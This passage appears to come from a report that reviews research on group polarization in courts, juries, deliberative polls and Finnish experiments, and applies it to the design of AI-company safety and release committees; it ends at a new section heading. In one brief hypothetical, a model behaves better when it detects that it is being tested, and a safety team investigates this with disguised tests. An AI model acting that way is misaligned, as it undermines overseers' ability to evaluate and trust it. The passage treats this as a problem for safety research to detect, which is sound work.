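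The panel's party mix made little or no difference in five areas. Republican and Democratic appointees voted almost identically in criminal appeals, in disputes over whether the government had taken private property, and in challenges to Congress's power to regulate commerce. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that precedent was clear enough to settle these cases, or that the judges agreed. The two parties' appointees differed on abortion and capital punishment, but their colleagues barely affected their votes. Republican appointees cast pro-choice votes about half the time and Democratic appointees about 70 percent of the time, whoever else was on the panel. Judges probably hold these views too firmly for two colleagues to change their votes.

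In race discrimination cases, Republican appointees voted for Black plaintiffs more often on all-Republican panels (43 percent) than on mixed ones, an anomaly that Sunstein and colleagues admit they can't explain.

In the study's sample, the judges' political side mattered but their sex did not. In sexual harassment cases, female judges were no more likely than male judges to favor the plaintiff, and having a woman on the panel did not change how the other judges voted, though some later research has found such effects.

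### Persuasion, politeness or fear of exposure

The voting records don't show why a lone judge has so much influence or why one yields, but Sunstein and colleagues suggest that several causes operate at once.

Outnumbered judges often go along with the majority. A dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the result, and can annoy colleagues the judge will work with for years. Some of the apparent moderation may therefore be politeness. It may also be a trade, in which the lone judge makes the decision unanimous in return for a narrower written opinion. Counting votes would not reveal that trade, so it might understate the lone judge's influence.

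The majority on a mixed panel also has reasons to moderate its position. Three like-minded judges may become more extreme together, but when one judge disagrees, the other two hear the opposing arguments and know that their colleague could publish a dissent if they stretch the law. Sunstein and colleagues call the influence of this possible dissent the whistleblower effect.

Their best evidence for it comes from an earlier study by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller, in which judges' decisions could be compared with something close to a right answer. The Supreme Court had told lower courts to accept a government agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Panels of three Republican appointees accepted interpretations they might be expected to dislike only 33 percent of the time. Panels with two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee accepted them 62 percent of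 the time. A single potential critic apparently made the others much more likely to follow a rule they already knew. Some of the rejected interpretations really were unreasonable, but it is hard to see why uniform panels would have met so many more of them.

One objection is that judges, unlike the Colorado residents, hear trained lawyers argue both sides, which should supply any missing arguments. Sunstein and colleagues reply that lawyers argue both sides before every panel, mixed or not, so their presence can't explain why the panels differ. This suggests that, outside the courts too, membership still matters after a balanced briefing, at least when the people briefed then deliberate only with allies.

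A more serious weakness is that nobody recorded the judges' views before they met. The party of the appointing president is only a rough guide to what a judge thought of a case beforehand, and judges can change their votes without changing their minds. The study is therefore good evidence that mixing membership changes decisions, but much weaker evidence that it prevents group polarization in the strict sense.

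Expertise may also upset the balance. Miller and Curry (2017), in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who sit with a specialist in the relevant area of law are especially likely to vote in line with that specialist's ideology. Similarly, a safety committee whose members hold opposed views might still follow its only biologist on every question about biological weapons, so that one person would in effect decide those questions.

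### Mock juries and the limits of variety

The most awkward result for the case for mixing comes from research on juries. Sunstein describes a study of punitive damages, which juries award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. About 3,000 people in 500 mock juries each chose an amount before deliberating.

Whenever the members' median award was above zero, deliberation generally raised it. High awards rose sharply, but low awards rose too, so this was more than ordinary polarization. Juries often awarded at least as much as the highest sum any member had named beforehand. The researchers attributed this to an imbalance in the arguments. When the defendant is a company, "we need to send a powerful signal" is easy to say and hard to answer, and people who want a smaller award have no equally forceful argument.

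The same study tested whether variety within a group limits the shift. Sunstein illustrates the question with two groups of six people who rate nuclear power from −5 to +5.

| | Members' views before discussion | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow group | +1, +2, +2, +2, +2, +3 | +2 |
| Wide group | 0, 0, +2, +2, +4, +4 | +2 |

In the jury study, the size of the shift depended on the median of the members' views, not on how widely they were spread. That finding implies that both groups should move about equally far, to roughly +3, even though the wide group looks far more diverse.

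Variety alone therefore does not prevent polarization. Sunstein says that mixed groups also polarize if they lean one way overall. The wide group includes people who are neutral or enthusiastic about nuclear power, but nobody who opposes it. To remove the lean, the organizers would have to add opponents until the median approached zero.

This seems to conflict with the finding on judges, where one opponent in a group of three made a difference even though the majority still leaned the same way. But the two findings may be compatible. A third of a panel is a large minority, and replacing one judge changes the group's average view as well as its spread. Judges can also publish a dissent, while jurors normally can't. And the jury study varied how strongly people agreed, rather than adding someone known to be on the other side.

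### What the view predicts for a safety committee

Applying this theory to safety committees is an inference. If every member favors release, their private risk estimates should fall during the discussion, and if every member fears it, the estimates should rise. The first committee may then settle on weaker safeguards than any member would have chosen alone, and the second may settle on stronger ones. The theory applies equally to both committees, so it gives a company no reason to worry about only one of them.

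The jury study suggests one possible reason. If some arguments are easier to make than to answer, they will move both committees in the same direction. In one company the argument might be that a competitor will release a similar model next month anyway, and in another that nobody can rule out a disaster. Mixed membership would not fully correct this imbalance, because the dissenters would have to answer the same argument.

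A committee that leans toward release but includes one firm skeptic should drift less than one without a skeptic. On appeals courts, one judge from the other side changed the majority's votes by between 5 and 12 percentage points on average, and by far more on some subjects, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. An evenly split committee should move toward the middle. Sunstein expects this to happen less if people hold fixed positions and see one another as members of rival groups. A company could easily create both conditions by seating its safety team across the table from its product team.

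If a rule specifies exactly which test score blocks a release, uniform and mixed committees should usually reach the same answer, as uniform and mixed panels of judges did in criminal appeals. Composition should matter more where the rule leaves room for judgment, as OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized" does. Colleagues may barely affect members with firm views on AI risk, as happened with judges in abortion cases.

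Safety committees also meet repeatedly, often with the same members, while almost every experiment involved a single session. Sunstein predicts that like-minded people who meet regularly will shift a little further each time, until they hold positions that none of them would have accepted at the start. When he wrote this in 2000, there appeared to be no study testing it and no good account of when the shifting stops. He thinks one thing that might stop it is the arrival of new members with new arguments.

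## The view that procedure matters more than membership

A group can hear new arguments without gaining new members if its briefing includes those arguments or a moderator asks for them. James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, thinks much depends on how a discussion is organized, as do his co-author Robert Luskin and several researchers in Finland. They expect little drift if members read balanced materials, talk under a neutral moderator and give their final answers in private.

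### Social pressure and the merits

In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish two ways discussion changes opinions. The first is what they call social dynamics, in which people seek approval, avoid disagreement and defer to confident speakers. The second is weighing the merits, in which people change their minds because of arguments and evidence.

Social dynamics should usually make a group's members more alike and more extreme, whereas weighing the merits should shift their views in no consistent direction. Some people hold strong views because they have heard only one side, and a good discussion should moderate them. Others are near the middle because they have never thought much about the issue, and a good discussion may give them reasons to take a firmer position. If these two starting points are about equally common, well-run groups should polarize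 about half the time, and groups ruled by social dynamics much more often.

To test this, Luskin and colleagues converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. They defined a group's polarization on an issue as

*P* = (*m₁* − *m₀*) × *S*

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are again the group's averages before and after discussion, and *S* is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. *P* is positive when the average moves toward the nearer end of the scale. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.65 scores +0.05, and so does a group that goes from 0.40 to 0.35. They defined homogenization as

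*H* = *s₀* − *s₁*

where *s₀* and *s₁* are the standard deviations of the members' views before and after. *H* is positive when views become more alike.

The measure of polarization can score a group as more moderate when it has ended up further from neutral on the opposite side. For example, a group that goes from 0.6 to 0.1 scores −0.5. Luskin and colleagues almost never saw a swing larger than that.

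### The results of 21 deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues pooled 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most of the polls took place in Britain and the United States, and their subjects ranged from the British monarchy to electricity supply in Texas. Each group discussed several issues, for a total of 2,601 group-issue pairs.

The table compares the results with those from Colorado. Participants there used a ten-point scale, so one point is a ninth of the full range.

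| | 21 deliberative polls | Colorado experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average polarization | −0.022 | about +0.14 in Colorado Springs, +0.05 in Boulder |
| Share of cases in which the group polarized | 45.4% | 87% |
| Fall in the spread of views | 0.013 | about 0.05 |

On average, groups in the polls moved toward the middle by less than 2.5 percent of the scale. The share of groups that polarized was not clearly different from half. Views became more alike in 59.5 percent of cases, though usually not by much.

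Luskin and colleagues also looked for signs that members with higher social status had swayed the rest. They checked whether each group moved toward the initial views of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members. For each trait, groups did so in slightly less than half of cases.

Groups in the polls moved more than these averages suggest, because they moved toward the middle about as often as away from it. Ignoring direction, the average group moved by 0.092 on an issue. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that the groups that polarized did so by roughly 0.08, which is further than the Boulder groups moved. The balance between the two directions is more reassuring for an organizer who averages hundreds of groups than for a company with a single release committee, because that one group could still move a long way on a particular model.

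Some of this movement is probably noise, because people often answer the same question a little differently the second time. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) tried to remove this noise statistically in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*. They treated each answer as the sum of a person's general left–right position, their view of the specific topic, and random error, and did not count changes in the error as persuasion.

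They applied this method to a day of meetings in 19 American cities in June 2010, where nearly 3,000 people discussed the national budget. The organizers seated participants at random, usually about ten to a table, so some tables happened to be more like-minded than others. More than thirty research and advocacy organizations, both liberal and conservative, helped prepare the reading material. Opinions did not change as group polarization would predict. Participants who thought their table's discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings.

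### What the polls cannot show

Fishkin, who invented deliberative polls, co-wrote *Deliberative Distortions?*, which assesses them. This is a reason to treat the result with care, but not to dismiss it, because the data are public and the meetings that Esterling and colleagues studied used a different format.

A more serious problem is that a rate near one half has more than one explanation. Open-minded reasoning would produce it if the two kinds of starting point were equally common, as Luskin and colleagues assume, but random changes of opinion would produce it too. The polls are strong evidence that discussion need not consistently polarize groups, but weaker evidence that the participants reasoned well.

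The pooled analysis also compares people's answers only with their own earlier ones. *Beyond Polarization* describes two online deliberative polls in which some of the almost 8,000 respondents answered the questionnaires without joining any discussion. These people's views consistently became more alike, presumably because they had time to think again. People who deliberated converged on some questions and spread out on others. The slight convergence in the 21 polls may therefore have little to do with discussion.

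Good procedure also does not stop a group's views from shifting toward those expressed in its discussion. In a third event covered by *Beyond Polarization*, with 617 participants in 116 groups, researchers used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from the transcripts. When people in a group expressed more support for a proposal, the group tended to move further toward it, and the pattern was nearly as strong among members who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger where speakers justified their positions better, but no stronger where they introduced more new information, which casts some doubt on the idea that people shift mainly because they hear new arguments. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not vary what the groups said.

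The biggest limitation is that the groups in deliberative polls are mixed as well as moderated. Luskin and colleagues list three features that probably keep polarization low: members are recruited and assigned at random, nobody asks the group to agree on anything, and organizers discourage members from announcing which option they prefer. To separate the effects of membership and procedure, experimenters have to hold one constant and change the other.

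### Like-minded groups with a moderator

Researchers in Finland held a one-day discussion about immigration in the spring of 2012. They mailed a questionnaire to 12,000 adults in the Turku region and used 14 of its questions to score attitudes from 0 to 14, with higher scores for people more favorable to immigration. They left out people near the middle and invited skeptics and supporters to take part.

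The researchers randomly assigned the 207 people who came either to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four skeptics and four supporters. Every group followed the same procedure. Participants first saw a short factual briefing on immigration, then talked for about four hours, including lunch, with a trained moderator. The moderator read out rules about respecting other people's opinions, giving reasons for their own and staying open to other points of view. Another 369 volunteers only filled in questionnaires.

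The table shows how attitudes had changed by the end of the day. The last column gives this change minus the change among people who only filled in questionnaires.

| | Change in score | Change relative to people who did not take part |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics in mixed groups | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Skeptics in like-minded groups | +0.67 | +0.2 |
| Supporters in mixed groups | about 0 | about +0.5 |
| Supporters in like-minded groups | slight rise | more than +0.5 |

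Skeptics in mixed groups moved from 4.33 to 6.12. Skeptics in like-minded groups also became more favorable to immigration, which surprised the researchers because group polarization should have made them more hostile. Supporters in like-minded groups polarized only slightly, and the change was barely statistically significant.

The last column shows that skeptics who stayed at home also became more favorable, by 0.49 points, either because the questionnaire made them think or because people with extreme first answers tend to give milder ones the next time. The like-minded groups moved only about 0.2 points further, which is too small a difference to rely on with just 42 skeptics in five groups. The safest conclusion is that a day of moderated discussion among fellow skeptics did not make them more extreme.

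Supporters who stayed at home became less favorable to immigration by 0.51 points, while those who took part did not. So compared with the people at home, all four kinds of participants moved toward tolerance, rather than polarizing or meeting in the middle.

Membership mattered too. With the same briefing, rules and moderation, skeptics moved more than twice as far in mixed groups as in like-minded ones, and 14 of 44 crossed to the other side of the scale, compared with 6 of 42. The comparison is not quite fair, because by chance the skeptics in mixed groups started further from the middle. The difference also faded, and three weeks later the skeptics from like-minded groups had risen to 6.15, about the level the mixed groups had reached on the day they met.

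Dropout weakens all of these results. The researchers invited 183 skeptics and 183 supporters, but only 86 skeptics and 121 supporters came. The skeptics who stayed away were more opposed to immigration than those who came. The skeptic groups therefore lacked some of the people most likely to pull the others toward a harder line, which made this an easier test for the moderators.

### Like-minded groups with and without rules

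Every group in the 2012 experiment had a moderator, so it cannot show what moderation contributes. In November 2014, a Finnish team that included some of the same researchers ran a second experiment, which divided people into like-minded groups and varied the procedure. The groups discussed the status of Swedish, which is the language of a small minority in Finland and a compulsory school subject for Finnish speakers.

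*Samtal om svenskan* (Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 187 Finnish speakers, again divided into skeptics and supporters. Everyone received the same neutral briefing and talked for two hours, face to face or by video. Half of the groups had an active moderator and written rules, while the other half talked freely with a moderator present who did not intervene.

The results again use a scale from 0 to 14, on which higher scores mean a more positive view of Swedish.

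| | With rules and active moderation | Free discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters | −0.03 | +0.37 |
| Average polarization | −0.16 | +0.31 |

In free discussion, skeptics became more skeptical and supporters more supportive, but with rules and active moderation, skeptics became less skeptical and supporters hardly moved. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) reports the same pattern but appears to draw on the same experiment, so it is not a separate confirmation.

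This is the best direct evidence that procedure matters when membership stays the same, but it is fairly weak. Lindell and colleagues used one-sided tests at the 10 percent significance level, and even by that lenient standard, the shift among skeptics in free discussion was not significant by itself. The tests also treat participants as independent, although group members influence one another, so the results are probably less certain than they appear. As in 2012, the most critical people were the least likely to turn up.

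The effects were also small. On the 0-to-1 scale, the rules and moderator reduced polarization by about 0.03. In the 2012 experiment, skeptics in mixed groups had moved about 0.08 further toward the other side by the end of the day than skeptics in like-minded groups. The comparison is rough because the topics and discussion lengths differed, but it doesn't support the claim that procedure matters *more* than membership.

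Free discussion in Finland also polarized groups by only about 0.02, far less than in Colorado. The neutral briefing or the Colorado groups' instructions to seek a consensus may explain the gap, but a national difference or the topic could explain it equally well.

The rules make procedure and membership hard to separate. One was to be open to the fact that people in the wider society held different views, and another was to look at the question from other people's positions. In a like-minded group, members following such rules have to supply the disagreement that a dissenter would otherwise bring. This can work only if they know roughly what a dissenter would say. Most Finns could probably guess the case for or against compulsory Swedish lessons, but members of a release committee may not know that a particular safeguard has a flaw.

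### What moved the skeptics

If fellow skeptics did not push the participants of 2012 toward tolerance, the briefing may have. Participants answered 43 percent of factual questions about immigration correctly before the discussions and 63 percent afterwards, and the gains came on questions that the briefing had covered. But skeptics who learned more did not change their opinions significantly more than those who learned less. The briefing also left out controversial matters such as crime and unemployment, so it was an unlikely source of persuasive arguments for either side.

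The second experiment supports the same conclusion. The free discussions still showed some polarization, even though everyone had read the neutral briefing. The briefing was apparently not enough to prevent polarization without someone to make the group use it.

Participants may also have felt pressure to sound tolerant. Many Finns disapprove of open hostility to immigrants, and the skeptics were on a university campus with a moderator listening. The researchers doubted that this explained the result, because the questionnaires were anonymous and the skeptics in like-minded groups kept becoming more tolerant after going home. Neither point is decisive, because a person can learn during the day which views are respectable and still answer accordingly on an anonymous form three weeks later.

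The supporters of Swedish offer a better test of whether moderators simply made people sound more tolerant of minorities. Supporters in the moderated groups became noticeably more willing to agree that Swedish lessons should be voluntary, which is the skeptics' best-known demand, while supporters in free discussion moved slightly in the opposite direction. If moderation had only made people sound more tolerant, the moderated supporters should have become more supportive of Swedish. Their shift suggests that the rules encouraged people to see something in the other side's case. The rules may also have encouraged people to appear reasonable, since almost three-quarters of Finnish speakers wanted the lessons to be voluntary.

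These explanations have different implications for a safety committee. A moderator who gets people to examine weak arguments should reduce drift in both directions. One who signals which answer is respectable would cause drift toward complacency in a company that admires speed and toward alarm in one that admires caution. The ratings after the meeting might look the same in either case.

The Finnish groups had another advantage that a committee would lack, because colleagues who have worked together for years know each other's views. The participants in 2012 were strangers, and the researchers never told them who was in their group. Some of the skeptics may therefore have chosen arguments that would also appeal to an opponent, in case one was present.

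### Groups with no moderator at all

Unmoderated groups of like-minded people do not always polarize, which weakens the procedural view. The groups that Jachimowicz and Puppe studied did not, although they also had no briefing and no rules of discussion beyond a time limit. They chatted for only about five minutes on average before voting on how much money to keep.

Jachimowicz and Puppe varied both membership and the decision rule among their 216 participants. Under the unanimity rule, a group whose members failed to agree got nothing to allocate. Under the median rule, the group's decision was the middle of its three votes, so members didn't need to agree. The rule made little difference overall. Groups kept an average of 5.3 of their 10 points under unanimity and 5.7 under the median rule, a gap that could be due to chance. Of the 37 groups that used the median rule, 29 still voted unanimously.

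The one exception was the like-minded selfish groups, which kept 7.6 points under the median rule and 6.8 under unanimity. Requiring agreement made their decisions more generous, though a critic of consensus might expect the opposite. This fits a shared norm of fairness, and fairness was also the most common kind of argument in the chats. People who wanted to keep more points often proposed keeping fewer than they had chosen in private.

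Membership had a modest effect. People who had privately kept a lot reduced their share from 8.81 points to 6.52 when they voted in mixed groups, a somewhat larger drop than in like-minded groups. Generous people in mixed groups raised their share from 3.16 to 3.86. As in the like-minded groups, these changes mostly disappeared when participants decided alone again. *Deliberation and Polarization*, a newer account of the experiment, calls discussion "a temporary depolarizing mechanism".

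This evidence has limits. The participants were mostly students, they were dividing small sums, and the members of like-minded groups did not know they were like-minded. Jachimowicz and Puppe had planned to treat five points as the fair amount to keep, but changed this to six after seeing the first decisions and reclassified the participants and groups accordingly.

Even so, the experiment shows a gap in the evidence from deliberative polls, which measure only what people think privately at the end. An organizer who looked only at the final private answers in this experiment would have concluded that discussion did almost nothing and missed the change in the joint decisions.

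### From a citizens' weekend to a release committee

Applying these findings to AI companies is an inference, and some of the evidence for the procedural view may not carry over. Deliberative polls avoid joint decisions, while a release committee exists to make or recommend one. Luskin and colleagues expect groups that must decide together to defer more to an emerging majority. A committee can still collect private ratings before and after it meets, but its members know that a recommendation is due and that their colleagues will see who delayed it.

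A balanced briefing also depends on people who disagree. In the American budget meetings, organizations from both sides helped write the briefing. In an AI company, the employees who trained and tested a model may be the only ones who know enough to describe its risks. If they all think the model is safe, their briefing may be accurate and still leave out the best reasons for doubt. Someone with a different view would have to help write it, so the company would still need mixed membership in the group that writes the briefing, if not on the committee.

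The rules would need some changes too. One of the Finnish rules was that there were no right or wrong opinions and that nobody had the final truth. This suits a debate about language policy, where people mostly disagree about values, but it could lead members of a safety committee to treat a measured failure rate as an opinion.

The two views make different predictions. Suppose a company gave a committee of like-minded employees a briefing that outside critics had helped write, a neutral moderator, and private ratings before and after discussion. The ratings should move toward the committee's initial lean in about half of cases if procedure matters more, and in most cases if membership does. The Finnish results favor the first prediction for citizens who do not know one another. There appears to be no comparable experiment with AI company staff.

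## The view that like-minded expert groups are worth keeping

Mixed membership and careful procedure are remedies for like-mindedness. Some political scientists and legal scholars think like-mindedness is also useful, because an unpopular idea may need time among supporters before it can withstand criticism. They want people who share a view or a problem to discuss it on their own first and then meet their critics.

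### Why people with little power may need their own room

In mixed groups, high-status members start more of the conversation and have more influence over it. Sunstein says this happens partly because low-status members doubt their abilities and partly because they fear retribution. A dissenter on a committee may therefore never speak up. He says enclaves of like-minded people may have made feminism, the civil rights movement and religious conservatism possible. He thinks a society with more enclaves has more arguments to draw on but also more extremism, and he knows of no formula for balancing the two.

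Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality*, go further and propose that organizers of public forums set up enclaves for people with little influence over policy. Without experts and high-status citizens in the room, members can find out which interests they share. They may also reconsider their opinions more freely than in a mixed group, where they would be busy defending them. If the group does become more extreme, it may be right to, just as abolitionists were right about slavery when most Americans in the early 1800s thought their position extreme.

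That example shows that polarization can lead toward the truth, not that it usually does. Sunstein's examples of enclaves also include hate groups and cults.

Karpowitz and colleagues also point out that members of an enclave may share an opinion, an identity, or only a position in relation to the issue. Immigration lawyers, for instance, all have a stake in immigration policy but may disagree about what it should be. Experiments on polarization have mostly used groups that shared an opinion, so their results may not apply to groups that share only a position.

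### A panel on broadband in Silicon Valley

Their evidence comes from a forum in October 2006, when more than 40 cities in Silicon Valley were planning a wireless broadband network. The organizers chose 12 people from groups that seldom had broadband at home, including low-income, elderly, disabled and rural residents. Over three weekends, the panelists studied a briefing paper, questioned 11 experts, and agreed on ten pages of recommendations. Another 15 people from the same groups only filled in questionnaires.

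The share of panelists who could explain how broadband differs from dial-up rose by 25 percentage points, to more than 90 percent, compared with a rise of 7 points among those who stayed at home. The panelists also raised two subjects that the organizers had left out, users' privacy and the public's role in planning the network. This directly supports the claim that enclaves produce new arguments.

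By the last weekend, all 12 panelists could name an important disagreement within the group. Some opposed free service for poor households, partly because they thought people would not value what they had not paid for. A committed minority insisted on free service. The panel settled on a "free or discounted tier" with the same speed, privacy and security as full-price service.

The study is small, and one of its authors directed a research center that helped organize the forum. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it also had no mixed panel for comparison. They inferred that the panel had not polarized harmfully because panelists reported disagreements and reached compromises. Ratings of the policies before and after deliberation would have been stronger evidence. The panel agreed quickly on the one yes-or-no question, whether governments should get involved in broadband at all. Any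 shared leaning on that question could have grown stronger without anyone noticing.

### Equality in the Finnish groups

In *Talking with like-minded people*, Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund (2017) compared like-minded groups with mixed ones, using the 207 participants in the 2012 immigration experiment. They expected discussion to be more equal in the like-minded groups, and expected people with fewer resources to leave those groups more confident that they could take part in politics.

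The evidence on equality was mixed. People with more resources tended to be more active in both kinds of groups, but people with fewer resources felt more equal in the like-minded ones. The organizers had sorted people by opinion rather than by status, so a like-minded group could still contain both confident and hesitant speakers. Similarly, senior researchers could do most of the talking in a safety team whose members share a worry.

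Mixed groups also need not be unpleasant for people in the minority. In *Disagreement and Deliberation*, Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2021) examined three Finnish experiments with 542 participants in total. Most people felt heard and respected however much their group disagreed, and those far from their group's average view were about as satisfied as the rest. Disagreement lowered satisfaction only in discussions of nuclear power, and only slightly. But the nuclear power groups were also the only ones that had to vote or write a joint statement, so they were the most like a committee.

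### A safety team in a product company

Applying this argument to AI companies is an inference, because none of these studies included company staff. Karpowitz and colleagues' definition of a disempowered group includes people who lack influence on one particular issue, whatever their other advantages. A small safety team in a company that depends on product sales could therefore qualify, even though safety researchers are usually well educated and well paid.

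Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when it detects a test. At a launch meeting, someone will reasonably ask for evidence, and if there is none yet, the discussion will probably move on. In a team that shares the worry, colleagues can suggest how the model might detect a test and compare its behavior in obvious and disguised tests. A clear result could persuade people who never shared the worry, or it could show the team that it was wrong, a correction that political enclaves seldom get.

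However, some worries about AI can't be tested in practice, which leaves the team with only its members' arguments. It may then drift toward alarm, or toward complacency if its members all trust safeguards they built themselves. The members of a safety team may also share an opinion, a position and an identity, whereas the broadband panelists shared only a position at first. Karpowitz and colleagues accept that a group with a stronger shared identity would be a harder test of their proposal.

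A product team can also be an enclave. If its members meet every day and the safety researchers are scattered among them, the company has given only the product staff a like-minded group of their own.

### Variety between groups

The legal scholar Heather Gerken has proposed looking for variety between institutions instead of within each one, which she calls second-order diversity. In *DisIntegration*, Anders Walker (2020) uses this idea to defend colleges and other places where minority students and faculty can be in the majority.

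Suppose 16 people sit on four committees of four, and four of the 16 hold a minority view. They lose every majority vote if each committee gets one of them, but they control one committee if all four sit together. Abramson discusses Gerken's idea as it applies to juries and explains that power rotates from case to case because juries differ in membership. He rejects this approach because he thinks each jury should represent the community while doing impartial justice.

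A release decision raises a similar difficulty because a company makes it only once for each model. Groups therefore cannot take turns holding power, as they can when many juries decide many cases. A safety team that controls its own discussions affects the outcome only if its conclusions reach the people who decide.

Separate groups may still help a company by preserving a variety of ideas. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) simulated 100 problem solvers in a ring, each connected to its four nearest neighbors. In every round, each solver copied a neighbor's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. Mixing different types of solvers worked best when they differed in ability. When they differed in knowledge, placing similar solvers next to each other worked best in the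 long run, because the network as a whole kept different ideas for longer.

This suggests that a safety team should combine different skills but have time to pursue its own ideas before hearing from the rest of the company. But the simulation leaves out much of what makes committees difficult. It gave its solvers the exact quality of each solution and did not model any pressure to please others.

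### Whether difference beats ability

Keeping experts together means giving up some of the benefits of mixing them with other people. The best-known mathematical case for those benefits is a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a group's members take turns working on a proposed solution, each either improving it or leaving it alone, until none can improve it further.

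*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of how this works. Four solutions, A, B, C and D, are worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Ann can improve A to B and C to D, Ben can improve only B to C, and Cat can improve only A to B. (The names are added here.) The average results below assume that every starting point is equally likely.

| Team | Average value reached |
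|---|---|
| Ben alone, or Cat alone | 0.69 |
| Ann alone, or any number of copies of Ann | 0.75 |
| Ann and Cat | 0.75 |
| Ben and Cat | 0.81 |
| Ann and Ben | 1.00 |

Ann is the best individual, but Ben and Cat together do better than any number of copies of Ann, who would all get stuck at B. Adding Cat to Ann doesn't help, even though they are different, because Ann can already do everything Cat can. As with the newcomer in the nine-argument example, a different member helps only by adding something the group lacks.

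The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that any other solution can be improved by at least one solver, and that one solver is better on average than the rest. Under these conditions, a large enough group picked at random from a still larger pool outperforms an equally large group of the pool's top performers. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the statement of the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial.

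Thompson imagines six solvers, each available in unlimited copies. A random group of fifty will almost certainly include all six, and the six together always find the best solution. But the top fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes every solver with a group of copies of one solver, so it is of little use in deciding whom to hire.

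Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten randomly chosen search methods beat the ten best ones. Thompson reproduced this result, but found that groups made as different as possible did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* offers an explanation closer to Hong and Page's. On hard enough problems, the best individual searchers tend to use similar methods, while a more varied group explores more possibilities and its members are less likely to all get stuck at once. Both findings can be true if some variety helps but maximum variety does not.

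Two other assumptions, both noted by Romaniega, matter more for safety bodies: everyone in the model ranks the solutions the same way, and nobody ever makes a solution worse. Members of a release committee may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a persuasive member can talk the others out of a good safeguard. Romaniega also proves an opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity, from assumptions he considers more realistic. He still regards diversity as one important factor among others.

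Whether diversity or ability matters more probably depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, and ability more for difficult technical problems. If this holds for safety work, specialists should look for flaws in a safeguard, and a more varied group should estimate how likely someone is to exploit them.

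None of this shows whether demographic variety improves decisions. Hong and Page's model concerns differences in how people see a problem and search for solutions, which are closer to differences in training and job experience than in sex or nationality. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different concepts of diversity can lead to unjustified conclusions. A company therefore can't use the theorem as evidence for demographic variety, or Thompson's critique of the theorem as evidence against such variety.

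### Google's 2019 council

A mixed committee can also fail before its members discuss anything. On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Kent Walker, 2019) said the eight members would provide "diverse perspectives". They included a philosopher, a mathematician, a former diplomat and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

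On April 1, Fortune (2019) reported that employees had published an open letter demanding James's removal over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. Nearly 2,500 employees signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google ended the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. Google had planned for the council to meet four times that year, starting in April.

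The experts MIT Technology Review consulted disagreed about what had gone wrong. Jake Metcalf, who studies technology ethics, criticized Google for letting "viewpoint diversity" outweigh James's hostility to transgender people. Others blamed the company for not explaining how it had chosen the members, or pointed to the council's lack of power to stop a project. Ellen Pao, the founder of Project Include, criticized Google for not telling the members who they would be working with.

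Defenders of like-minded groups can point out that a mixed group can't benefit from its disagreements if people refuse to let it meet. The Google employees could reply that they objected to one of the eight members, not to mixed membership. Sunstein wants diversity only among reasonable views, and he thinks people can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which one is right. But people at Google disagreed about which views were reasonable. The episode shows that choosing a mixed committee can be contentious, but it isn't evidence of how such a committee would reason.

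### Enclave first, mixed review second

The main objection to like-minded groups is that they are the most prone to drift toward extreme views if their members never face opponents afterwards. Members of a safety team may meet every week, like one another, and see the product team as a rival, and each of these conditions tends to increase polarization. Sunstein sees the most serious danger in total or nearly total isolation, rather than in like-minded discussion itself.

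Defenders reply that enclaves should be one stage in a longer process. Karpowitz and colleagues want contact with outsiders before and after the private discussion. Their panelists read a briefing paper and questioned experts before they deliberated, and several months later the organizers presented the recommendations to 60 people from local governments, community groups and broadband companies. Sunstein adds that an enclave is unlikely to change anything unless its members eventually talk to people outside it.

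This order has a drawback. In the hidden-profile experiments, groups did much better when members shared information before stating their preferences, and a team that has already agreed on a recommendation will find that hard. The team would probably do better to give the mixed committee its test results and reasons before its recommendation. Even then, as Sunstein notes, hearing the other side sometimes makes people more certain of what they already think.

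No study described here compares groups that meet separately first with groups that are mixed from the start, so the case for meeting separately first rests on argument and on a panel of 12 people. The arrangement also depends on the company's leaders, who can decline to hold the mixed review, ignore what the safety team brings to it, or dismiss the team's members.

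## The view that authority and incentives outweigh membership

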